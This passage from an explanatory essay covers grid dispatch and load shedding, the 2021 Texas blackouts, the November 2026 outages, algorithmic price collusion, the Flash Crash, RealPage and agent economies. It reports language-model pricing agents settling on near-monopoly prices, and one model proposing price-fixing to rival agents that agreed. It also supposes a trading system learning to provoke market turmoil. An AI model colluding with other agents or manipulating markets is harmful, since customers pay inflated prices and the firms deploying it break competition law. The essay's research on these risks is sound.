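For decades, and mostly without AI, grid software has performed the kind of calculation that moved Alder's 100 megawatts to Birch. Supply and demand on a grid have to match almost continuously because electricity is expensive to store in large amounts. On American grids, most large generators spin in step at a speed that keeps the current alternating at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). When customers use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole grid.

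Operators balance supply and demand in stages. A day ahead, they forecast demand and decide which plants should be ready to run. During the day, software recalculates each plant's output, typically every five minutes, and automatic controls adjust some plants every few seconds. Operators also hold capacity in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large plant or line.

### The cheapest schedule

In each run, the software chooses an output gⱼ for every plant j so as to

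minimise Σ pⱼgⱼ,

where pⱼ is the cost of a megawatt-hour from plant j. The outputs must add up to demand, no plant can exceed its capacity, and no line can carry more than its limit. If the lines have room to spare, the answer is to use the cheapest plant first, then the next cheapest, until supply meets demand.

In an ordinary hour, Alder's region needs 1,000 MW. Wind and hydropower supply 600, and Birch supplies the other 400 for $14,000. On a cold evening when demand reaches 1,250 MW, Birch runs at its full 500 and Alder supplies the last 150. In many markets, the most expensive plant in use sets the price that all of them are paid, so that evening Birch earns $50 per megawatt-hour for power that costs it $35 to make.

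Revenue from a few such evenings a year may not cover the Alder plant's upkeep. If its owner closes it, the region's capacity drops from 1,400 MW to 1,100, and the next time demand reaches 1,200 the region is 100 MW short, even though every hourly calculation was correct. Some regions guard against this by paying plants to stay available. Texas has mostly relied on letting prices rise very high during shortages, so that a plant can earn enough in a few hours to stay open.

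### Who loses power in a shortage

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some electricity users to keep the rest of the grid running. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the operator can disconnect only three districts, each using 100 MW. Its analysts have assigned a value to the electricity each district would go without: $4,000 per megawatt-hour in the first, $8,000 in the second and $20,000 in the third. The software's rule is to

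minimise Σ cᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is the power cut from district i and cᵢ is the assigned value of an hour without each megawatt. The cuts must add up to 100 MW, and no district can lose more than it uses.

Cutting power costs least per megawatt in the first district, so the software cuts that district off entirely, at a cost of $400,000 an hour. Sharing the shortage equally would cost about $1.07 million an hour.

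| Rule | First district | Second district | Third district | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise assigned cost | 100 MW | 0 | 0 | $400,000 |
| Same, but no district loses more than half | 50 MW | 50 MW | 0 | $600,000 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 MW | 33.3 MW | 33.3 MW | $1,066,667 |
| Minimise cost, with the first district valued at $12,000 | 0 | 100 MW | 0 | $800,000 |

The formula has no term for fairness, but an operator can add fairness as a limit, as in the second row, at an extra cost of $200,000 an hour. In the last row, the analysts have raised the first district's value, perhaps because many people there rely on medical equipment at home, and the whole blackout moves to the second district. An increase from $7,999 to $8,001 would also have moved it, so a small error in a survey can decide which district loses power.

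The rule also doesn't rotate the outage if the values stay the same, so a three-day shortage would leave the first district dark for three days. Suppose instead that the district's value rises by $1,000 for each hour it goes without power, as the houses get colder. Software that chose afresh every hour would move the outage to the second district in the sixth hour, when the first district's value reached $9,000. At least those two districts would then take turns losing power, although the rule doesn't require rotation.

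Economists usually estimate the value of avoiding an outage by asking households what they would pay to avoid one and businesses what one would cost them. In a 2015 report for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Michael Sullivan and colleagues put the cost of a one-hour outage at about $3,300 per megawatt-hour for households and $21,800 for medium and large businesses. A rule that used these figures would generally cut off homes before factories. Rich households can also offer more than poor ones to avoid the same outage, so an analyst who values each district by what its residents would pay makes the rule depend partly on their incomes.

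Alder would do badly under such a rule. If analysts value electricity partly by the business it supports, the electricity used in Alder lost value when the plant closed and its suppliers left. The dispatch calculation would have helped cause the shortage, and Alder would then lose power under the load-shedding calculation.

### Texas in February 2021

Texas had to ration power on a large scale during a winter storm in February 2021. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and the grid reliability body, NERC, counted 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states that went offline, lost output or failed to start. For more than two days, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was without an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below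 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, many of the remaining plants could have disconnected automatically.

ERCOT ordered utilities to cut customers off. The Texas cuts lasted nearly three consecutive days and peaked at 20,000 MW, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Smaller cuts in neighbouring regions brought the total to 23,418 MW, which FERC and NERC call the largest controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some of them for four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages, from causes including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

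In Texas, ERCOT told each utility how many megawatts to cut, based on its share of peak demand, and the utility chose the circuits. Utilities spared circuits with hospitals and other critical sites, and tried to spare those with relays that cut power automatically when the frequency drops. In the formula, this amounts to giving protected circuits a value too high to cut and all other circuits the same value. The formula then gives no reason to cut one unprotected neighbourhood rather than another.

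Utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but the cuts were so large that few spare circuits were left to switch to. Some homes stayed dark for days, while office towers in city centres stayed lit because they shared protected circuits.

FERC and NERC also found that load shedding cut power to gas facilities that supplied power plants. The simple formula cannot represent this, because it assumes that cutting 100 MW reduces the shortage by 100 MW. If the first district contains a compressor that pumps gas to a 150 MW plant, cutting the district off saves 100 MW but loses 150 MW, so the region's shortage grows from 100 MW to 150 MW.

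### Which neighbourhoods went dark

In *Frozen Out in Texas* (2021), Juan Pablo Carvallo and colleagues compared night-time satellite images of the state from before and during the storm. They found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mainly white areas, and that differences in income did not explain the gap. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) studied Harris County, which includes Houston, partly using mobile phone data, and found that the outages hit low-income and minority areas harder.

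Neither method can fully separate the cuts ERCOT ordered from other causes of darkness, since ice also brought down local lines and an unlit house may be empty. But damage to local lines does not easily explain a gap that large. The gap could have arisen without anyone considering race, if hospitals and other protected sites are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. Decades of decisions about where to build them would then have done much to determine which neighbourhoods lost power.

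### The $9,000 price

Texas officials intervened much more directly in the price. The state capped the wholesale price of electricity at $9,000 per megawatt-hour and valued the power that customers go without at the same figure. At that value, the 20,000 MW cut at the worst point was worth $180 million an hour. A 2024 survey for ERCOT estimated the value at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour, which would have made the same cut worth $700 million an hour.

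ERCOT's software was supposed to raise the price towards the cap as supplies ran short. However, it did not count customers who had lost power as demand, so it underestimated the shortage, and at times the price dropped to about $1,200. On 15 February the Public Utility Commission of Texas, whose members the governor appoints, ordered ERCOT to correct this. The commissioners reasoned that the price should be highest when customers are losing power, because that is when scarcity is greatest. Many plants could not respond to any price because they had frozen or had no gas.

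ERCOT stopped ordering cuts shortly before midnight on 17 February but held the price at $9,000 until the morning of the 19th. Potomac Economics, which monitors the Texas market, estimated that the extra hours added $16 billion to the cost of power. It later said that far less money would change hands if ERCOT corrected the prices, because many companies had both bought and sold power. Brazos Electric, a power cooperative, received a bill of about $2 billion and filed for bankruptcy.

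The software had followed its pricing rule, and officials overrode it within a day because they disliked the result. This is evidence against the idea that people lose control of a market once software sets its prices. But officials did not reverse the extra charges. The state Senate voted to have them recalculated, but the House never passed the measure. Legislators instead let power companies borrow billions of dollars to cover their costs, and customers may be repaying some of that debt for 30 years.

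### Who answered for it

The political reaction was quick. ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive, and several board members resigned. By the end of March all three utility commissioners had announced their resignations. The legislature required power plants to prepare for extreme weather and gave the state's top politicians more control over who sits on ERCOT's board. The new commissioners lowered the price cap to $5,000.

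The courts gave less help to people who had lost money or relatives. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT, a private non-profit corporation, has the same immunity from lawsuits as government bodies. Later that year a state appeals court ruled that power generators had no duty to retail customers to keep supplying power. In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the commission's order on the $9,000 price.

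The immunity ruling supports Winner's claim that control over infrastructure is political in itself, since the court treated running a grid as a form of governing. The ruling also made it harder for the public to challenge ERCOT in court. Texans could still remove the people in charge, and the resignations and new laws fit the sceptics' view that such control depends on political support. But these changes came after the deaths, and ERCOT itself kept control of the grid.

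### What carries over to AI

People and fixed rules made these decisions, so the Texas case is not evidence about whether an AI system would seek political influence. Load shedding also did not cause the shortage, and even a perfectly fair rule would have left 20,000 MW of demand without power at the worst point.

An AI system with the same list of protected circuits and the same orders would probably have imposed a similarly unequal burden, cutting power to much the same neighbourhoods without any interest in who lived there. If engineers trained it on utilities' past decisions instead of giving it a list, it could learn to spare the circuits that utilities had usually spared. Investigators in Texas could read the lists and question the people who wrote them, but with a learned system they might have to run thousands of test cases to discover what values it was in effect using.

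An AI system could also do better than the utilities did. Many electricity meters can now disconnect a single home remotely, so software could rotate outages house by house and spare people who depend on breathing machines. But someone would then have to decide how to weigh the needs of millions of households against each other, instead of setting priorities for a few thousand circuits.

The need for fast decisions limits public debate with or without AI. ERCOT's staff had minutes to act on 15 February, so any public argument over the values behind their decisions had to happen before the emergency, when few people were paying attention to them.

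### What AI does on grids now

Conventional dispatch already runs largely without human review. ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, and its staff could not check every target the software sets. They can check its input data, but errors get through. ERCOT found that faulty input data caused most of the abnormal prices in its real-time market, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. In August 2025 it was developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner.

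By then ERCOT was already using AI for forecasting. Looking up to a week ahead, one tool predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and another predicts how much power large flexible users, such as cryptocurrency mines, will draw. Staff use the results to spot trouble, and neither tool controls a plant. The forecasts still affect whether customers have electricity and how much they pay for it. If a forecast for Alder's region is 50 MW too low on a cold evening, the operator may have too few plants ready and have to cut customers off. If forecasts are regularly too high, customers pay for idle plants.

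ERCOT listed more ambitious applications only as possibilities, including language models that would recommend emergency actions such as load shedding. It said adoption had been slow partly because people find it hard to understand how the models reach their results. It also cited incomplete data and security rules that limit cloud computing.

Wilden reports that utilities elsewhere use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Maintenance raises the same question about values as load shedding, though it sounds less political. A model that ranks repairs by the number of customers each one protects will tend to leave rural lines until last.

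AI may also speed up the studies that show whether the grid can take a new power plant or data centre. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working together on machine learning for such planning. Hendrik Hamann, a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told a government conference in July 2026 that studies that now take months or years could run "literally in minutes", according to Power Magazine. He leads work on such models, so his estimate needs independent testing. Faster studies would help in Texas, where the governor paused new data centre connections in 2026, but someone would still have to decide who connects first when there is too little power for everyone.

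The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon planned to test AI advisers for control rooms in the laboratory's operations centre. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* mentions advice on power shutoffs during wildfires, which would also involve choosing who goes without electricity. The researchers said they wanted to support human oversight without giving operators too much information.

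In closed-loop control, a system acts on the grid, measures the result and adjusts without waiting for a person. Grids have used simple versions for decades, such as relays that cut power when the frequency drops. Learned systems have gone furthest in controlling individual assets. Tesla's Autobidder software trades the output of large batteries and decides when they charge and discharge. Letting a learned system dispatch power for a whole region would be a much bigger step. Verdantix found that utilities make only limited use of AI for autonomous real-time control, which suggests that few have moved far toward this, though some may be running trials.

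Regulators have written few rules specifically for automated decisions in electricity grids. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), no US state utility commission had specifically addressed utilities' use of AI in their operations by August 2026. The only formal inquiry was in Arizona, which had asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they used AI in forecasting, buying and planning. Existing reliability standards apply whatever software a company uses. Some require strict control over changes to critical systems, which may be difficult for a company that often updates its model.

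### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a run of computer failures led some people to suspect that AI was already disrupting American infrastructure. Microsoft's email service stopped working, and on 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide. Within days JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages. None of the main failures was a power cut. Edwards (2026), in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had told Fox News that a technology expert thought "super intelligence" could be responsible. Mullin suggested that AI programs that rewrite code were causing ripple effects in older systems.

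The causes that companies and agencies reported did not support this. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) lists a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, an internal update at Apple, routine maintenance at the National Security Agency and a hidden defect at Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) adds that the Microsoft defect dated from July but caused no trouble until traffic rose while about 14% of server capacity was unavailable. The failure then spread from server to server. At the FAA, a surge of data overwhelmed old equipment after work on a new router, and the agency's head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

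The number of failures was also less unusual than it seemed. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reported that Americans had sent the tracking site Downdetector more complaints that week than in any other week of the past year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the service disruptions. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many old systems at once, which strains those systems. Walker also notes that engineers who write code faster with AI leave reviewers more to check. If either explanation is right, AI disrupted services without controlling them or having any political aim, though people still chose when to install the patches.

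That guess remains plausible. On 24 November, ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quoted the director of national intelligence, who described separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, and a data scientist who thought nobody had fully explained them. Four days after the ground stop, the transportation secretary had said the root cause was still unclear. Officials who suspected an AI system of causing such a failure would have had to decide whether to switch it off before knowing whether it was to blame.

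## What pricing and trading algorithms show

Unlike a dispatch program, which follows a rule that people wrote, a program that learns to set prices can arrive at a strategy that nobody wrote and that would often be illegal if people had agreed on it. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing programs reach prices above the competitive level without an agreement between people. Researchers can study this in simulations, so it offers an unusually direct test of whether systems that only pursue profit can cost the public money without anyone intending it.

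### Why two sellers might keep prices high

Two shops sell the same kettle, and each chooses a high or low price every week. The table gives one shop's weekly profit.

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 10 | 2 |
| Own price is low | 15 | 6 |

If the shops compete for only one week, each earns more by choosing the low price, whatever its rival does. It earns 15 instead of 10 if the rival's price is high, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival's price is low. Both shops therefore choose the low price and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both kept prices high.

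Competing every week changes the calculation, because a shop that undercuts its rival can expect the rival to respond. Suppose that after any undercutting both shops charge the low price forever. How much this deters a shop depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit next week. Keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ),

while undercutting is worth

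15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting when 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, or δ ≥ 5/9, where δ is the shop's discount factor. For a patient shop with a discount factor of 0.9, total discounted profit is 100 if it keeps its price high and 69 if it undercuts, so it keeps its price high. At 0.5, the totals are 20 and 21, so it undercuts.

This works even if the shops never communicate with each other. That matters legally because competition law mostly targets agreements between firms and does not forbid a firm from charging a high price on its own.

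### How a program can learn the pattern

Q-learning is a simple form of trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, where the situation might be last week's prices. After each week it revises one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this week's profit + δ × best estimate for the new situation).

The learning rate, α, determines how much one week's experience counts. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 60. The rival charges the high price as long as both shops did so last week, and otherwise charges the low one. Undercutting once raises the program's estimate for undercutting to 60.9, while charging the high price once raises its estimate for the high price only to 60.4, so undercutting looks better at first.

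With more trials, the estimate for undercutting levels off at 69, because the weeks that follow always earn little. Charging a high price earns 10 and still lets the program undercut a week later, a sequence worth 10 + 0.9 × 69, or 72.1. The estimate for the high price therefore rises above the estimate for undercutting and moves towards 100. The program now keeps its price high, though nothing in its table represents an agreement, a customer or a law.

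### Simulated learners

In that example the rival already punished undercutting. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two programs that both learned from scratch would reach the same result. Each could charge 15 different prices and remembered only the last round, so it faced 225 possible situations and had 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price in each situation. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time.

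The experimenters measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the level a monopolist owning both firms would reach. The programs averaged 85% in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. In the kettle game, 85% would mean a weekly profit of 9.40. With more competitors, profits fell to 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable. Even short punishments can deter undercutting. In the kettle game with a discount factor of 0.95, an undercutter gains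 5 and then loses 4 in each week of low prices, so two weeks of low prices are enough to wipe out the gain. When the experimenters removed the programs' memory, or gave future profits little weight, most of the extra profit disappeared.

Critics think the result depends heavily on the learning setup. At one typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue. A firm could train its program in simulation, but would need a good model of its rivals.

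The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that design choices can matter even more than time. A basic Q-learner revises its estimate only for the price it has just charged. A version programmed to assume that customers buy more at lower prices can also revise its estimates of what other prices might have earned, and its prices end up much closer to competitive levels. Calvano and colleagues themselves point to a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which programs with no memory, and so no way to punish rivals, restricted output even more than programs with memory. That looks like a mistake rather than collusion. Customers pay the same in either case, but a mistake should last only until a rival with a better program exploits it.

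### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) had no list of which stations used it, so the study identified likely adopters from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Because stations may adopt software when their local market is already changing, the study relied on adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which affect a station but depend little on its local market.

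Assad and her co-authors estimated in a 2020 working paper that adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by 9%, but only where they had local competitors. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. Better demand forecasting would not explain this, since it should have helped stations without competitors too.

A 28% rise in margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the increase adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.6%, to the price. Drivers might not notice, but across a whole country it would add up to a lot of money.

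The evidence has gaps, because the economists inferred who used the software and could not see how it worked. They knew of no direct evidence that any supplier or brand had behaved anticompetitively. Clark and Ershov's research summary in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) also discusses coordination through a shared software supplier. If that was the cause, the German case has less to do with programs learning from each other than with one company advising competitors.

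### Language models as shopkeepers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could reach high prices without the long training. In experiments from December 2023 and January 2024, two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating or mention that the competitor was also a program.

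The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, and profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first version also said that lower prices sell more, so the lack of that knowledge, which Asker and his co-authors identified in Q-learners, does not explain the difference.

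The agents' notes suggest one reason. A few mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and restarted the agent, which then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the notes affected prices, but only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, so there were probably other causes.

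GPT-4 is now outdated, and so are the models in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which divided up markets when they had to choose quantities of several products. But the August 2026 version of the paper by Fish and colleagues reports similar pricing with the much more capable GPT-5.2. A manager could read both sets of instructions and not guess which would lead to higher prices for customers. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that saying "the model did it" does not count as compliance.

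More capable agents can also collude by explicit agreement. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed price-fixing to the agents running competing vending machines, and that they had agreed. Each agent's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of how it would behave under a cautious employer.

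Other recent work suggests that collusion between language models is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Jussi Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell from 22% to 10% above the competitive level when the agents differed in patience. Adding more competitors, or pairing a language model with a Q-learner, broke up the collusion. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that their result held when firms used different pricing agents. Real shops will often differ in these ways. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) is one of several newer papers on markets where the competing models differ.

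There is less evidence from actual companies. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. However, firms whose markups were already growing may have been more eager to buy the tools, and markups can rise without collusion.

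### Half an hour in May 2010

Trading programs are the best-known example of automated systems causing disruption that nobody wanted. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US markets, investigated it together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

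Traders were already nervous that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

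High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began selling too, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

This made the selling program sell faster, because its rule tied sales to recent volume on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, a program following a 9% rule sells 1,800 in the next. If they pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, even if nobody new wants to buy. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had used some manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and the first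 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover while the program was still selling. Individual shares took longer to recover because many firms' systems had stopped trading as a precaution. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

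US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with trying to move prices by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash, but his motive was money, and neither he nor the mutual fund company is known to have had any political aim.

### What trading halts can and cannot stop

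The market had circuit breakers that could halt all trading, but the fall was not quite large enough to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC introduced a pilot that paused trading in a company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. In 2013 a second pilot began to replace it. This one blocked trades outside a band around the recent average price, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. Regulators also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

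These rules also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015 they triggered more than 1,200 pauses in individual shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020 as investors reacted to the pandemic, but prices kept falling after some of the halts.

The 2010 Flash Crash is weak evidence that automated trading can reshape a society, because life had mostly returned to normal by the end of the afternoon. Some investors did lose money on trades that the exchanges did not cancel, and regulators gained more control over trading. The crash would have been stronger evidence if it had bankrupted a large bank.

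It was also the easiest kind of failure to correct, because a share in a sound company was obviously worth more than a penny. There is no equivalent of a circuit breaker to stop a landlord from charging a family $50 a month too much in rent for five years.

### From rents to legislation

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. A 2024 lawsuit by the US Justice Department and several states alleges that landlords had to give the company information that competitors normally keep private. According to Oregon Business Report's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026), this included their actual rents, their discounts and which flats would soon be available. The lawsuit alleges that RealPage pooled this information to recommend rents, and pushed property managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

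Pooled information is valuable because the best rent to charge depends on what nearby buildings charge. A landlord with 100 flats who fills 98 of them at $1,500 collects $147,000 a month. At $1,600 the landlord collects $150,400 if 94 stay full, but only $144,000 if a cheaper building nearby draws tenants away and 90 stay full. Raising the rent is much safer if the software's data show that the other building is about to raise its rent too.

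Researchers disagree about how much rent-pricing software cost tenants. White House economists estimated in December 2024 that it added an average of $70 a month to rents in buildings that used it, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the effect of coordination at about $25 a month. They also found that landlords with the software cut rents faster than others when demand fell, so some of the software's effect came from ordinary good forecasting.

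The federal case ended in a settlement, which the Justice Department announced in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommended rents, and to train its models only on private data at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported court approval in May. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft told landlords that they could carry on mostly as usual.

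Ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit stayed out of the settlement, and in October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case that nine of them were still pursuing. In a separate lawsuit by tenants, a federal judge in Tennessee approved payments of $359.9 million by 41 property companies on 15 October, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the tenants' case against RealPage continues. The agreement covers rent paid from October 2018 to November 2025, according to Scripps News' *Overpay on rent?*. If the White House estimate is right, the payments for those seven years are less than a tenth of what the software cost tenants in 2023 alone, though the 41 companies were not its only users.

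By then rent software had become an election issue. Philadelphia, Seattle and other cities restricted it, and Fortune (2025) reported that the governors of California and New York signed laws against it in October 2025. New York's law, in force since December 2025, forbids landlords to set rents with software that coordinates between them. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to shared pricing algorithms in any industry. It forbids using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill to restrict rent software in May 2025, partly because he feared that it would keep useful information from landlords.

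RealPage sued the city of Berkeley in April 2025 and New York State that November, arguing that their laws restricting rent-pricing software violate its freedom of speech. The company therefore had a political aim, since it wanted those laws struck down, but its software went on recommending rents as before.

The case supports the sceptics who expect governments to step in when a system does visible harm. But tenants had been paying the disputed rents for about four years when they first sued in 2022, and for seven by the time of the federal settlement. Nobody will refund all of that money or bring back a family that left a city it could no longer afford.

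RealPage is also an easier legal target than the programs in the experiments, because its landlords knowingly sent data to a common supplier. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had used the same pricing software as one another without pooling their confidential data. Most of the new rules would be even harder to apply to two Q-learners that belonged to separate firms and used only public prices. A legislature could limit prices directly, as rent control does, but it would then have to decide what rent is fair.

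### When agents trade with one another

In 2010 people still decided what most trading programs should buy and sell. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI agents bought and sold on behalf of most people and companies. They classify such an economy by whether someone designed it or it emerged on its own, and by how permeable it is, meaning how easily it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a large, permeable one to emerge by default.

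In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their AI assistants negotiate, and the one whose owner cares less gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its owner wants more. Both people may be better off than if the room had gone to whoever clicked first. But the paper also cites early studies in which more capable assistants won better deals, so people who can pay for the best assistant might gain a little on every purchase. Those gains would add up if assistants negotiate thousands of times a day.

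In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published tests of a simulated marketplace in which AI customers dealt with AI businesses. The customers strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly helped a business far more than offering better quality. A market like that would reward companies for spending money on faster computers instead of better products, even if no agent or owner wanted that result.

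Tomašev and colleagues warn that something like the Flash Crash could spread from a permeable agent economy into the human one. Because people cannot supervise thousands of decisions a second, they argue for building safeguards in advance. One is a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a collapse in one market would not immediately empty people's bank accounts. A single company would probably have little reason to adopt this voluntarily if its competitors' agents could spend real dollars. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single participant controls how permeable the whole economy is. A completely sealed agent economy would also be useless, because agents could not buy anything that people want.

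In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same few AI models might take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also said a trading system might learn that it profits from market turmoil and act to make turmoil more likely. Such a system could have political effects without political aims, because a financial crisis can bring down a government.

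The evidence so far is mixed. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, put language models through a laboratory experiment that tests whether traders copy one another. The models relied more on their own information than human participants had, which suggests that they might cause fewer bubbles. But when the instructions guided them towards maximising profit, the models followed the crowd whenever that was the profitable choice.

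In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of the uses of AI that financial firms reported involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates the agents of 2025 and 2026, so the share may be higher now. If it grows, trading halts may work less well. The five-second pause in 2010 helped because it gave buyers with different views of what shares were worth time to come back. A pause would help less if most buyers were copies of the same few models and had all reached the same conclusion.

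## Whether economic weight moves governments without being used to

A minister who fears that a tax will drive away investment may drop it before any investor complains. If AI systems decided where a country's capital or electricity went, ministers might likewise adjust laws to suit those systems, even if no system asked them to. Political scientists have argued for half a century about whether business influences governments in this way. They use "structural power" for influence that comes from others' dependence on one's economic decisions, and "instrumental power" (unrelated to instrumental goals) for influence gained through deliberate political activity such as lobbying or campaign donations. Their evidence concerns human investors, so applying it to AI is an inference, but no closer parallel has been studied as much.

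### How investors can block a law without trying

Block (1987), in *Revising state theory*, reprinted his essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which first appeared in 1977. Its thesis, as Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Doesn’t Rule — But It’s Got Veto Power* (2021) summarises it, is that capitalists can get what they want without governing directly or even being well organised. Block was arguing with fellow Marxists who believed that far-sighted business leaders steered the state. He thought most owners understood what their own firms needed but not what kept a society stable. His explanation of why governments tend to favour business anyway has five steps:

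1. Officials need a healthy economy, whatever their politics, because it supplies their taxes and loans and because voters turn against whoever presides over a slump.
2. The health of the economy depends largely on how much private owners invest.
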